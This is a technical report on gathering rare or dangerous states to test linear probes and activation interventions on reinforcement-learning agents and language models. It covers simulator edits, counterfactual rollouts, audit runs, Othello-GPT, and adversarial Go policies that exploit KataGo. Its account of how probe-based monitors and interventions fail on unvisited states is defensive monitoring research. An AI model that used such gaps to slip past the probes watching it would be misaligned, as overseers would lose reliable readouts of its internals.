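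Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones covers states near its usual path, such as those it would enter after a slip, but rarely reaches states much further away. Suppose an agent has five actions and replaces 20% of its choices with uniformly random ones. An action that its policy never picks then has a 4% chance at each step. If a state requires five such actions in a row, each attempt reaches it with probability 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. Random actions also distort the labels for future behaviour. If the label is the agent's next move, a move from the random phase does not reflect the agent's plans.

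Witty and colleagues also started the agent from states that four human players had reached, and from states in the middle of other trained agents' games. People and trained agents can carry out long, purposeful sequences of actions, so they reach states that random actions don't. But they also have habits, and agents trained for the same reward may avoid the same states.

The agent's estimates of its future reward had small errors centred roughly on zero in ordinary play, but were consistently too high in the unfamiliar states. The network's output layer computes these estimates from the activations below it, so a probe fitted to visited states might fail in a similar way.

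### Handing control to another policy and back

A second policy can take the agent to states it rarely visits on its own. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random step. An exploration policy then acts for a fixed number of steps, and then the agent finishes the episode. They call the states where the agent resumes counterfactual because they use them to see what the agent would do if it had ended up there.

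Every state collected in this way is reachable, at least in the training environment, because valid actions led to it. How often each state occurs depends on the exploration policy. Frost and colleagues aimed to cover all reachable states equally because they lacked better information about where the agent would be used. They suggest favouring particular states when such information exists. A good exploration policy may be hard to obtain, but they avoided this problem by programming one by hand for a small maze of four connected rooms.

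They tested whether videos of the resulting episodes help people predict an agent's behaviour. Each participant, recruited through Mechanical Turk, watched ten videos and answered ten questions about episodes that began elsewhere in the maze. One group saw counterfactual episodes. The other two groups saw episodes that began in the usual starting room. One of these saw random episodes, and the other saw episodes containing the states where the agent was most certain of its action.

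| Videos shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three options | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Episodes with the most certain states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual episodes | 36.4% | 69.0% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. In the first task, counterfactual videos were significantly better than the others, but 36.4% is barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and each group had only ten people. The other two groups scored far below chance, which is more interesting. The agent usually succeeded from its normal starting room and failed from the test room, and one of the wrong options always showed a success. People who had watched only successes presumably chose that option. Data from visited states made their predictions worse than guessing, and it can do the same to a probe's predictions.

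An investigator collecting data for a probe would record the activations once the agent is back in control. The first few steps are the most valuable, since the agent may soon return to familiar states.

### Editing the simulator

If the simulator allows it, an investigator can set the state directly instead of waiting for the agent to reach it. Witty and colleagues built a version of Amidar for this purpose. Before a game began, they could remove one to four enemies, move one enemy along its track, add a line to the grid, mark up to four line segments as filled in, or start the player at a random location.

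Some of these starting positions can never occur in normal training, but a competent player should cope with all of them. In one example, filling in a single segment brought the level closer to completion but reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. After edits to the segments or the player's position, the agent often stood still. Agents trained with these two changes earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the edits did not make the game much harder.

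The main advantage of editing a state is that it can change one variable and leave the rest alone, whereas another player's game differs from the agent's own in many ways at once. An edit can therefore break a correlation that the policy maintains, as the constructed Hex boards did. The drawback is that nobody knows how often an edited state would occur in use, or whether it could occur at all, and a probe's error on an impossible state may not matter.

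Witty and colleagues also measured how far the last layer's activations were from those on training data. The distance was greatest for the edits that harmed play most. This is evidence that the activations were unfamiliar, but the researchers fitted no probes to test whether properties such as enemy positions could still be read from them.

### Networks with memory

Setting a state by hand is harder when the network has a memory. Moving the agent to a new location changes the environment but not the memory, so the investigator also has to decide what the memory should contain.

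Emptying a recurrent agent's memory returns the network to its condition at the start of an episode. Suppose we place the agent halfway along the upper path of the Frozen T-Maze with an empty memory. No probe could recover the colour of the signal, because the agent has never seen it. The way we set up the state causes this failure, but it could be mistaken for a missing representation. Keeping the old memory causes a different problem, because the stored information may contradict the new observation. The activations may then reflect a conflict that never arises in real episodes.

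A safer method is to give the network a history that leads to the state. The investigator can replay a sequence of actions from the beginning, or let another policy choose them, and feed the network every observation along the way. The history is then consistent, though the agent would not have chosen it. If the network also receives its previous action as an input, it should receive the action actually taken. For states the agent reached itself, the investigator can save the simulator's state and the network's memory together, then restore both later to generate many continuations from one rare event.

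The Amidar agent's input consisted of only the current frame and the three before it, so after a few steps in an edited game, all four frames come from that game. A language-model agent's state, by contrast, is the entire interaction. If an investigator edits one tool result in a transcript, the later messages are still ones the model wrote in response to the original result. To get a consistent history, the investigator has to cut the transcript after the edited result and let the model continue from there.

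### Searching for starting states

An investigator can search for informative starting states instead of choosing them by hand. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm called REACT. REACT begins with ten random starting positions, each encoded as a string of bits, and runs the policy from each. It then makes new candidates by combining two strings or flipping a bit, runs the policy from those, and keeps the ten highest-scoring positions. Altmann and colleagues run this cycle for 40 generations.

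The score rewards trajectories that differ from the others in the set. It adds together the distance to the nearest other trajectory in space and the smallest difference in two further quantities: the share of possible positions that the trajectory visits, and the policy's average certainty,

C(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the states and actions of trajectory τ, and |τ| is its length. The search therefore favours unusual levels of certainty, whether high or low.

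Altmann and colleagues evaluate the sets mainly by "fidelity", which measures how much the rewards vary between trajectories. In an empty grid, fidelity was about 0.35 for random starting positions and 0.75 for REACT. In a grid with holes, it was about 1.5 for random positions and just above 2 for REACT. REACT's search also found positions from which the agent stood still, which random starts sometimes missed.

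Results for a simulated robot arm depended on how long the policy had trained. REACT raised fidelity from 0.1 to about 0.8 for an early policy, ended close to the random baseline for an intermediate one, and brought no improvement for a fully trained one. The trained arm reached its target from nearly everywhere, so its reward varied little, but its activations may still have varied a great deal. To collect data for a probe, one could instead score candidates by their leverage, which favors activations that the existing data barely cover.

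Searching specifically for states where a probe is wrong finds failures efficiently but can't measure how common they are, because the error rate among the results reflects the effort put into the search. Estimating the probe's error rate requires a separate sample that the search did not select.

### Generated observations

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) generate the agent's input without using a simulator state. They first record 10,000 frames of the agent playing, with 10% random actions. They then train a generative model to compress each frame into a 100-dimensional code and reconstruct the frame from it. The training objective gives extra weight to the pixels that most affect the agent's decision and penalises reconstructions to which the agent responds differently than to the original frames.

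In the second stage, they search the space of codes by gradient descent for a frame that produces a chosen response. To find situations that look hopeless to a DQN agent, they minimise

T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

where qᵢ is the agent's value estimate for action i. For large β this is close to the highest of the estimates, so a low result means that even the best action looks bad. A further penalty keeps the code near those the generator met in training.

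The method exposed a flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game. Frames optimised for a high value of a given action often showed the oxygen almost exhausted, even when that action was not "up". Surfacing is the only sensible choice in that situation. In actual games, suffocation was the agent's main cause of death.

Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then generated frames for which the agent expected a low return. These frames showed red lights and other cars but never an imminent collision with a pedestrian. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how bad it is to hit people. In a simulator with distracted pedestrians, the agent ran them over.

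The generated frames alone would not have justified that conclusion. The generator had learned from a world where people hardly ever stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to draw such a scene. Of the generated frames, 73% differ noticeably from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, so the generator does more than copy. But rearranging familiar objects is easier than generating an event that is missing from the data. Reconstructing frames also loses some detail. When the agents played from reconstructed frames, the Pong agent's score stayed at 14, but the Q*bert agent's fell from 64 to 31.

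Generated frames have two further drawbacks for probing. They have no underlying game state, so a person has to label them by eye. The search also optimises the network's own output, so it may find inputs with activations that no real scene would produce.

Frost et al., Rupprecht et al. and Altmann et al. examined agents' behavior. None of them fitted a probe to the activations in the states they found, so their results are not evidence about what activations encode. Their methods would supply the states for such an experiment.

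### Audit runs aimed at gaps in the data

In October 2026, Li, Bi and Ding proposed a way to decide where a limited number of extra runs would help most, in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. They call these runs "probes", but the runs test a policy in the environment and don't read activations, so this report calls them audit runs.

An auditor has logs from an old policy and wants to estimate the average return of a new one. Let d(s, a) be how often the new policy visits each state-action pair, and q(s, a) how often that pair occurs in the logs and audit runs together. Li, Bi and Ding choose the audit runs to minimise

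Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

which equals 1 when q matches d and grows without limit as q approaches zero somewhere that the new policy goes. They allow only visit frequencies that some policy could produce, since a run can't jump to a distant state.

Audit runs aimed at a region the logs rarely cover lower Ψ more than ordinary runs of the new policy. If the new policy spends half its time in each of two regions, while the logs come 99% from region A and 1% from region B, then Ψ = 0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01 ≈ 25.3. If ordinary runs of the new policy make up a tenth of the final data, B's share rises to 5.9% and Ψ falls to about 4.5. If the same number of runs spent all their time in B, its share would be 10.9% and Ψ would be about 2.6.

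In practice, the auditor doesn't know d in advance, so the method works in three rounds. In each round, the auditor updates a model of the environment, chooses a new policy for the audit runs and collects data with it.

One test used LunarLander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. The logs came from a trained landing policy. The new policy was the same except that, at low altitude, it fired the left engine 20% of the time, so it drifted sideways into low-altitude states that were scarce in the logs. Its true average return was about 14. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimate with 1,000 logged episodes, for which the logs alone gave an error of 120.7:

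| Audit runs | Old policy with 20% random actions | New policy itself | Adaptive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 137.8 | 112.6 | 63.4 |
| 50 | 162.3 | 74.9 | 28.1 |
| 200 | 184.8 | 55.5 | 23.8 |

Random actions didn't help, while 50 adaptively designed runs did better than 200 runs of the new policy. In a driving simulation with 500 logged episodes and 100 audit runs, however, running the new policy gave a slightly lower error than the adaptive design.

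The criterion is designed for estimating an average, so very rare states have little effect on it. If a state accounts for one in 10,000 of the new policy's visits and is a hundred times rarer in the logs, it adds only 0.0001²/0.000001 = 0.01 to Ψ. Li, Bi and Ding leave estimating unusually bad outcomes to future work. For probing, an investigator could replace d with a target distribution that gives dangerous states more weight and use the same optimisation to plan the runs.

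### Acting, labelling and refitting

Doing audit runs in several rounds resembles an older method for training policies by imitation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that a policy trained on an expert's states soon leaves them. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where further mistakes are more likely. If it errs with probability ε on the expert's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps of its own. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, whereas a policy with the same error rate on its own states would average Tε = 0.1.

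Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The current policy acts, the expert labels every state the policy visits with the right action, and these examples are added to the dataset. A new policy is then trained on the whole dataset, and the cycle repeats. The expert may take some of the actions in early rounds so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant states. Under suitable assumptions, the process yields a policy that performs well on the states it visits itself.

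Li, Qiang and colleagues revived the method for language-model agents in 2026. At each turn of a software task, either a student model or a stronger teacher, picked at random, acts. The teacher supplies the preferred action for every turn, including those the student takes, and acts less often as training proceeds. In a variant, the student acts alone up to a certain turn and the teacher finishes the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%, beating the best alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points respectively.

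DAgger's loop could also train probes. The agent acts, a simulator or an annotator labels the states, and the investigator refits the probe to all the data so far. The reason for repeating the loop is different, however, because a new policy in DAgger visits new states, while a passive probe, one that only reads activations, doesn't affect which states the agent visits. The probe's errors therefore don't compound. If it is wrong on a fraction ε of the visited states, the expected number of wrong readouts in T steps is Tε, although the errors may come in clusters.

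The loop therefore improves coverage only if the investigator collects data differently in each round, for instance by starting from states with high leverage or states where two equally good probes disagree. The loop is also useful while the agent is still training, because the states it visits and its activations keep changing.

When a probe's readout can stop an action or make the agent try again, it affects which states come next, and an error can lead to states missing from the probe's training data. The investigator should therefore collect new data with these interventions switched on. If a teacher takes some of the turns, the outcome of a run no longer shows what the agent would have done by itself, so labels based on outcomes need care.

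### Late warnings in a driving model

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to imitate human drivers and another by reinforcement learning, using scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They then fitted linear probes to the policies' activations to predict which of 64 squares on a grid around the agent's own car a nearby vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later.

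More than 80% of the recorded trajectories are unremarkable, and fewer than 1% involve reversing. The probes on the imitation policy worked best for vehicles going straight and less well for turning ones. Their macro F1 stayed below 0.10, though it was higher than that of probes on the raw input.

Jeon and colleagues then examined simulated collisions. For each square, they compared the probability that the probe assigned to it shortly before a crash with its average over whole episodes. For the imitation policy, the signal was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second, which they judge too late to avoid a crash. The policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it provided far fewer collisions to analyse because it crashed less often. With 10,000 training scenes, its rate of collisions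 with other vehicles was 2.3%, compared with 7.3% for the imitation policy.

Jeon and colleagues interpret the late signal to mean that the policies failed to represent the dangerous vehicle in time. This may be right, but the probes were fitted mostly to ordinary driving, so they may have missed an earlier signal that takes a different form before a crash. Refitting the probes to the seconds before collisions, and testing them on whole held-out episodes, would help distinguish these explanations.

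Both policies also left the road more often when the researchers removed all other vehicles from the scenes, which should have made driving easier. Changing the internal prediction for another vehicle changed the readout of the car's own planned path in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the other, so prediction errors can affect the plan. The researchers corrected a mistaken prediction in only 16 cases for the imitation policy and 5 for the other, and they measured the outcome with another probe rather than by whether the drive ended safely.

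### Cyclic positions in Go

Dangerous states can be missing from even an enormous amount of experience. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, learned mainly from games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Although the opponent played poorly by ordinary standards, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

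The opponent's most effective strategy was to let KataGo build a closed ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it could no longer save the ring. Self-play seldom produces such cyclic groups because neither side has a reason to aim for them. For data collection, the opponent served as an exploration policy that had learned to lead KataGo into positions it played badly.

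KataGo's developers responded by adding constructed cyclic positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), along with repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new forms of the cyclic strategy.

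A probe's training set can fail in the same way, by covering the known examples of a danger but not its variants. After each refit, the investigator should therefore search for new failures as well as retest the old ones. The defeats alone are weak evidence about what KataGo's activations represent. The network may not represent that the ring is in danger, or it may represent this without using it. A probe refitted on many kinds of cyclic position could help distinguish these cases, since the positions can be labelled by playing on to see whether the ring can be captured.

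### Choosing a target when harm is rare

All these methods require deciding which states matter. Weighting every reachable state equally, as in the maze study, is a reasonable default for a small maze but not for a car, where most conceivable situations are irrelevant. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them almost ignores rare disasters. A compromise is to weight each kind of state by its frequency multiplied by the harm a wrong readout would cause there.

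Consider a probe that warns of collisions. The frequencies, harms and accuracies below are invented:

| Kind of state | Share of steps | Harm per error | Probe accuracy | Weight in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.899% | 0.001 | 99% | 0.9% |
| Near miss | 0.1% | 10 | 95% | 9.0% |
| Imminent crash | 0.001% | 10,000 | 50% | 90.1% |

The probe is 99% accurate when averaged over visited states. Its accuracy is 54% with the weights in the last column, and would be 74% if an error before a crash were ten times less harmful than assumed. These figures differ only in how they weight the states, and reasonable people could disagree about the harm by more than a factor of ten.

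This is a good reason to report accuracy separately for each kind of state, so that readers can apply their own weights. Each figure should come with the number of independent episodes behind it. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1% at the 95% confidence level, a probe must make no mistakes in 299 independent cases. Missed warnings and false alarms also need separate figures, because they cause different kinds of harm.

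Investigators should also report how they collected the states, because a probe may learn traces of the collection method, such as the jerky movements that random actions produce. To check for this, an investigator can fit the probe to states from one method, such as handing control back and forth, and test it on dangerous states from another, such as editing the simulator.

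## Interventions on the network's activations

Even a probe that works on dangerous states from several sources shows only that an investigator can read a property from the activations. The network may represent the property without using it. To test whether it does use it, the investigator can change the activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as one would expect if the property had changed.

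### How an intervention works

In the simplest kind of intervention, the investigator adds a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations at one layer,

h′ = h + α·w/‖w‖

and lets the later layers compute the output from h′. The number α sets the size and sign of the change. If the probe detects a locked door, a large enough negative α should make an agent that is looking for a key try the door instead.

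Any large disturbance can change an output, so the investigator repeats the test with random directions of the same length, as Allchin did with the hidden-automaton agents. A single random direction is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, though the probe's direction had much larger effects with the intended sign.

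Changes of equal length don't always disturb the network equally. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore adds two stricter controls: directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions moved the model's behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the effects of all the controls were near zero.

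An intervention tests a probe only in the states where the investigator runs it. Suppose the network stores the lock as x1 and the lamp as x2, and the agent tries the door whenever x1 is below zero. The probe fitted in the corridor has weights (½, ½). When the door is locked and the lamp works, the activations are (1, 1) and the readout is 1. Moving the readout to −1 along the probe's direction changes the activations to (−1, −1), and the agent tries the door as predicted.

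With a broken lamp, the activations are (1, −1) and the readout starts at 0. Moving the readout to −1 changes the activations to (0, −2). The lock activation has only fallen to zero, so the agent does not try the door. The probe therefore passes in every visited state but fails in this one. A milder failure occurred in the real web agent, where intervening along the probe's direction corrected fewer actions after the prompt format changed.

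### Othello-GPT

One early experiment tested interventions outside ordinary states. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of their opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. The model received only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board, and learned to predict the next move.

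Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million randomly generated legal games and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the random training set, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

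They then fitted probes for whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe gave a different state for one chosen square. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited information. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

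They ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it can't. Each test started from a real partial game and changed one square, so even the unreachable boards were close to reachable ones. Without the intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The baseline was no intervention rather than a random change to the activations, but a random change would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a specified board.

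### What linear probes changed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had scored poorly because of their labels rather than because the model encoded the board nonlinearly. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear accuracy on the model trained on random games rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layer.

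A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A linear probe can't compute this from "mine" and "to move" for the same reason it can't compute whether lock and lamp agree. The network contained the information, but the low linear score had given the wrong impression of how it was stored.

The new probes also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

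They also found that the model may change its method during a game. In the second half, the correct legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the model had a shortcut for nearly full boards. Interventions on 1,000 endgame positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model continued to use its representation of the board there. Success in earlier positions alone would have been weak evidence of this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later extended the probing to seven language models and also concluded that they learn to represent the board.

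### Broad and narrow experience

The model cannot have learned a separate response to an unreachable board, because no game leads to one. Successful interventions on such boards are therefore good evidence of a general code, in which the model represents each square separately and later layers combine the squares by the rules. Training on random legal games favours this code because each square's contents appear with many different arrangements of the surrounding squares, and the model must find legal moves in all of these positions, including absurd ones.

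An agent trained for reward may have neither advantage. Its policy limits the combinations it encounters, and it needs only the information that affects its own actions. The settled agent in the Frozen T-Maze could ignore the signal because the agent's location had always matched the signal. Changing the signal in such an agent's activations might have no effect, or might have an effect only at the start of the maze. The Othello result gives no reason to expect otherwise.

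The championship version of Othello-GPT also supports this, since its probe errors were more than five times as high as those of the version trained on random games. However, it was trained on about 180 times fewer games, so the higher errors could come from having less varied games or just fewer of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of training by replacing some of each model's chosen moves with other legal ones, called detours. The model trained on random games still performed well, while the championship model soon failed.

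Vafa and colleagues also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. These models predicted valid turns nearly every time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, and their navigation broke down after detours. The location could therefore be readable from the activations on ordinary routes even though the models represented the city poorly.

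### Learned simulators of Breakout and Pong

A learned simulator predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can train inside it. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (March 2026), Zhang probed two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS predicts sequences of image tokens with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise.

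Zhang used 10,000 frames per game, with labels from the console's memory, but does not state which policy produced the frames. This matters in Breakout, where a skilled player keeps the paddle under the falling ball. A probe for the ball's horizontal position could then partly read the paddle's position instead. The best linear probes had these R² values for Breakout:

| Source of activations | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
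|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and score are uninformative, because a probe on the pixels does equally well. The ball's position is more informative, but in IRIS the component that turns images into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the game's future added only 0.02. In Pong, probes on both simulators reached at least 0.95 for the ball.

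On Breakout, Zhang shifted the activations at layer 5 of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the shift. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations.

The conclusion is too strong for this test, which shows that the output is sensitive to these directions but not that the simulator uses them to represent the ball or paddle. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to α² along almost any direction that affects the output, and the correlation between |α| and α² is about 0.97 over evenly spaced values of α. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison and does not check whether shifting the ball's direction to the right moves the predicted ball to the right.

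### Good readouts from unused directions

A probe can also decode a property accurately and still give a direction that does nothing. Emneby and colleagues showed this for unpenalised probes in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Even if a principal direction has no real relation to the label, chance produces a small covariance between them in a sample of n. With λ = 0 in the ridge formula, the resulting weight has a typical size of

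σ_label / (σ_v √n)

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction. The less the activations vary there, the larger the weight becomes.

Such a weight may barely affect the readout on ordinary data but dominate an intervention. Suppose that the network uses one direction, along which activations have a standard deviation of 1, and ignores another, along which they have a standard deviation of 0.001. A probe gives these directions weights of 1 and 10. In ordinary states, variation along the ignored direction changes the readout by only about 0.01. But the shortest change to the activations that raises the readout by 1 is (1, 10)/101, or about (0.01, 0.10). This moves them only 0.01 along the direction that the network uses, so the output hardly changes. The probe would also be unreliable in a rare state with an unusual value along the ignored direction.

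Emneby and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a small transformer that predicts the symbols of a random process with three hidden states, for which the correct output after any change in the belief state is known exactly. The second was Llama-2-7B with the birth-year data. There they replaced the activation along the probe's direction for one person with its value for another, then compared the model's predicted decade of birth with the second person's. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by optimising the effect of interventions:

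| System | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

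All errors are mean squared errors. The unpenalised probes decoded best in both systems but were useless for interventions. On Llama, an error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. Even the ridge probe gave only partial control there, reducing the typical error from about 3.7 decades to 2.7.

The problem was visible in held-out error on Llama but not on the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe's held-out error was less than a tenth of the ridge probe's. One direction with almost no variance carried 91.5% of that probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by the results of interventions and recommend that others do the same. Their evidence covers only one large model and only probes for numerical properties, while most probes used in practice are classifiers.

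A failed intervention is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a property, because the best direction for reading the property may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a general reason why the two can differ. The weights of a standard linear classifier are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ is the within-class covariance. Σ⁻¹ helps the probe cancel noise, but it also turns the weights away from the direction of Δμ.

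*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a strong effect on later layers. This substantially improved steering and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable signal for correct answers into an intervention, but none consistently improved the answers on held-out questions.

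### Activations that the network never produces

A successful intervention can also mislead, because the edited activations may be ones that the network never produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these changes are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small example from the paper, adding the average difference between two classes changed the network's decision as intended, but for one input it did so only through a unit that no natural input activates.

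Copying activations from real states, instead of inventing them, can still produce an unnatural result if the copying is along a single direction, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a layer has two activations. The first differs between inputs A and B but has no effect on later layers. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs. A has activations (1, 0) and B has (−1, 0). Copying the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from A to B adds (1, 1) to B and gives (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, so the output may change to A's answer through a pathway that was inactive for both inputs.

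Methods that search for effective directions are especially prone to this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, to four language models. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", they trained DAS with three types of pathway present. On average, 81% to 100% of its successful interventions got most of their effect from the hidden pathways. Distance from the nearest natural activation did not reveal these false successes, which on this task tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

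Replacing the whole activation vector at one place with a recorded one is safer. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen's test detected no successful swap of this kind that relied on abnormal activity in later layers. But the test detected at most 2.6% of false successes when each affected unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal.

A complete swap also provides less information. In a network without memory or side connections, replacing an entire layer reproduces the other input's output. To learn what one property does, the investigator needs two real states that differ only in that property, or must swap only some of the activations and risk an unnatural combination.

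Grant and colleagues reduce that risk by training the intervention to produce activations close to the average of real ones with the desired combination of values. This training requires recordings of that combination. A settled agent in the Frozen T-Maze produces activations for a green signal on the upper path and a purple one on the lower path, but none for green on the lower path. The investigator could construct that combination by editing, but would have no real example to compare it with until the agent had slipped on the ice or someone had placed the agent there with a consistent history. No such recording can exist for an unreachable Othello board.
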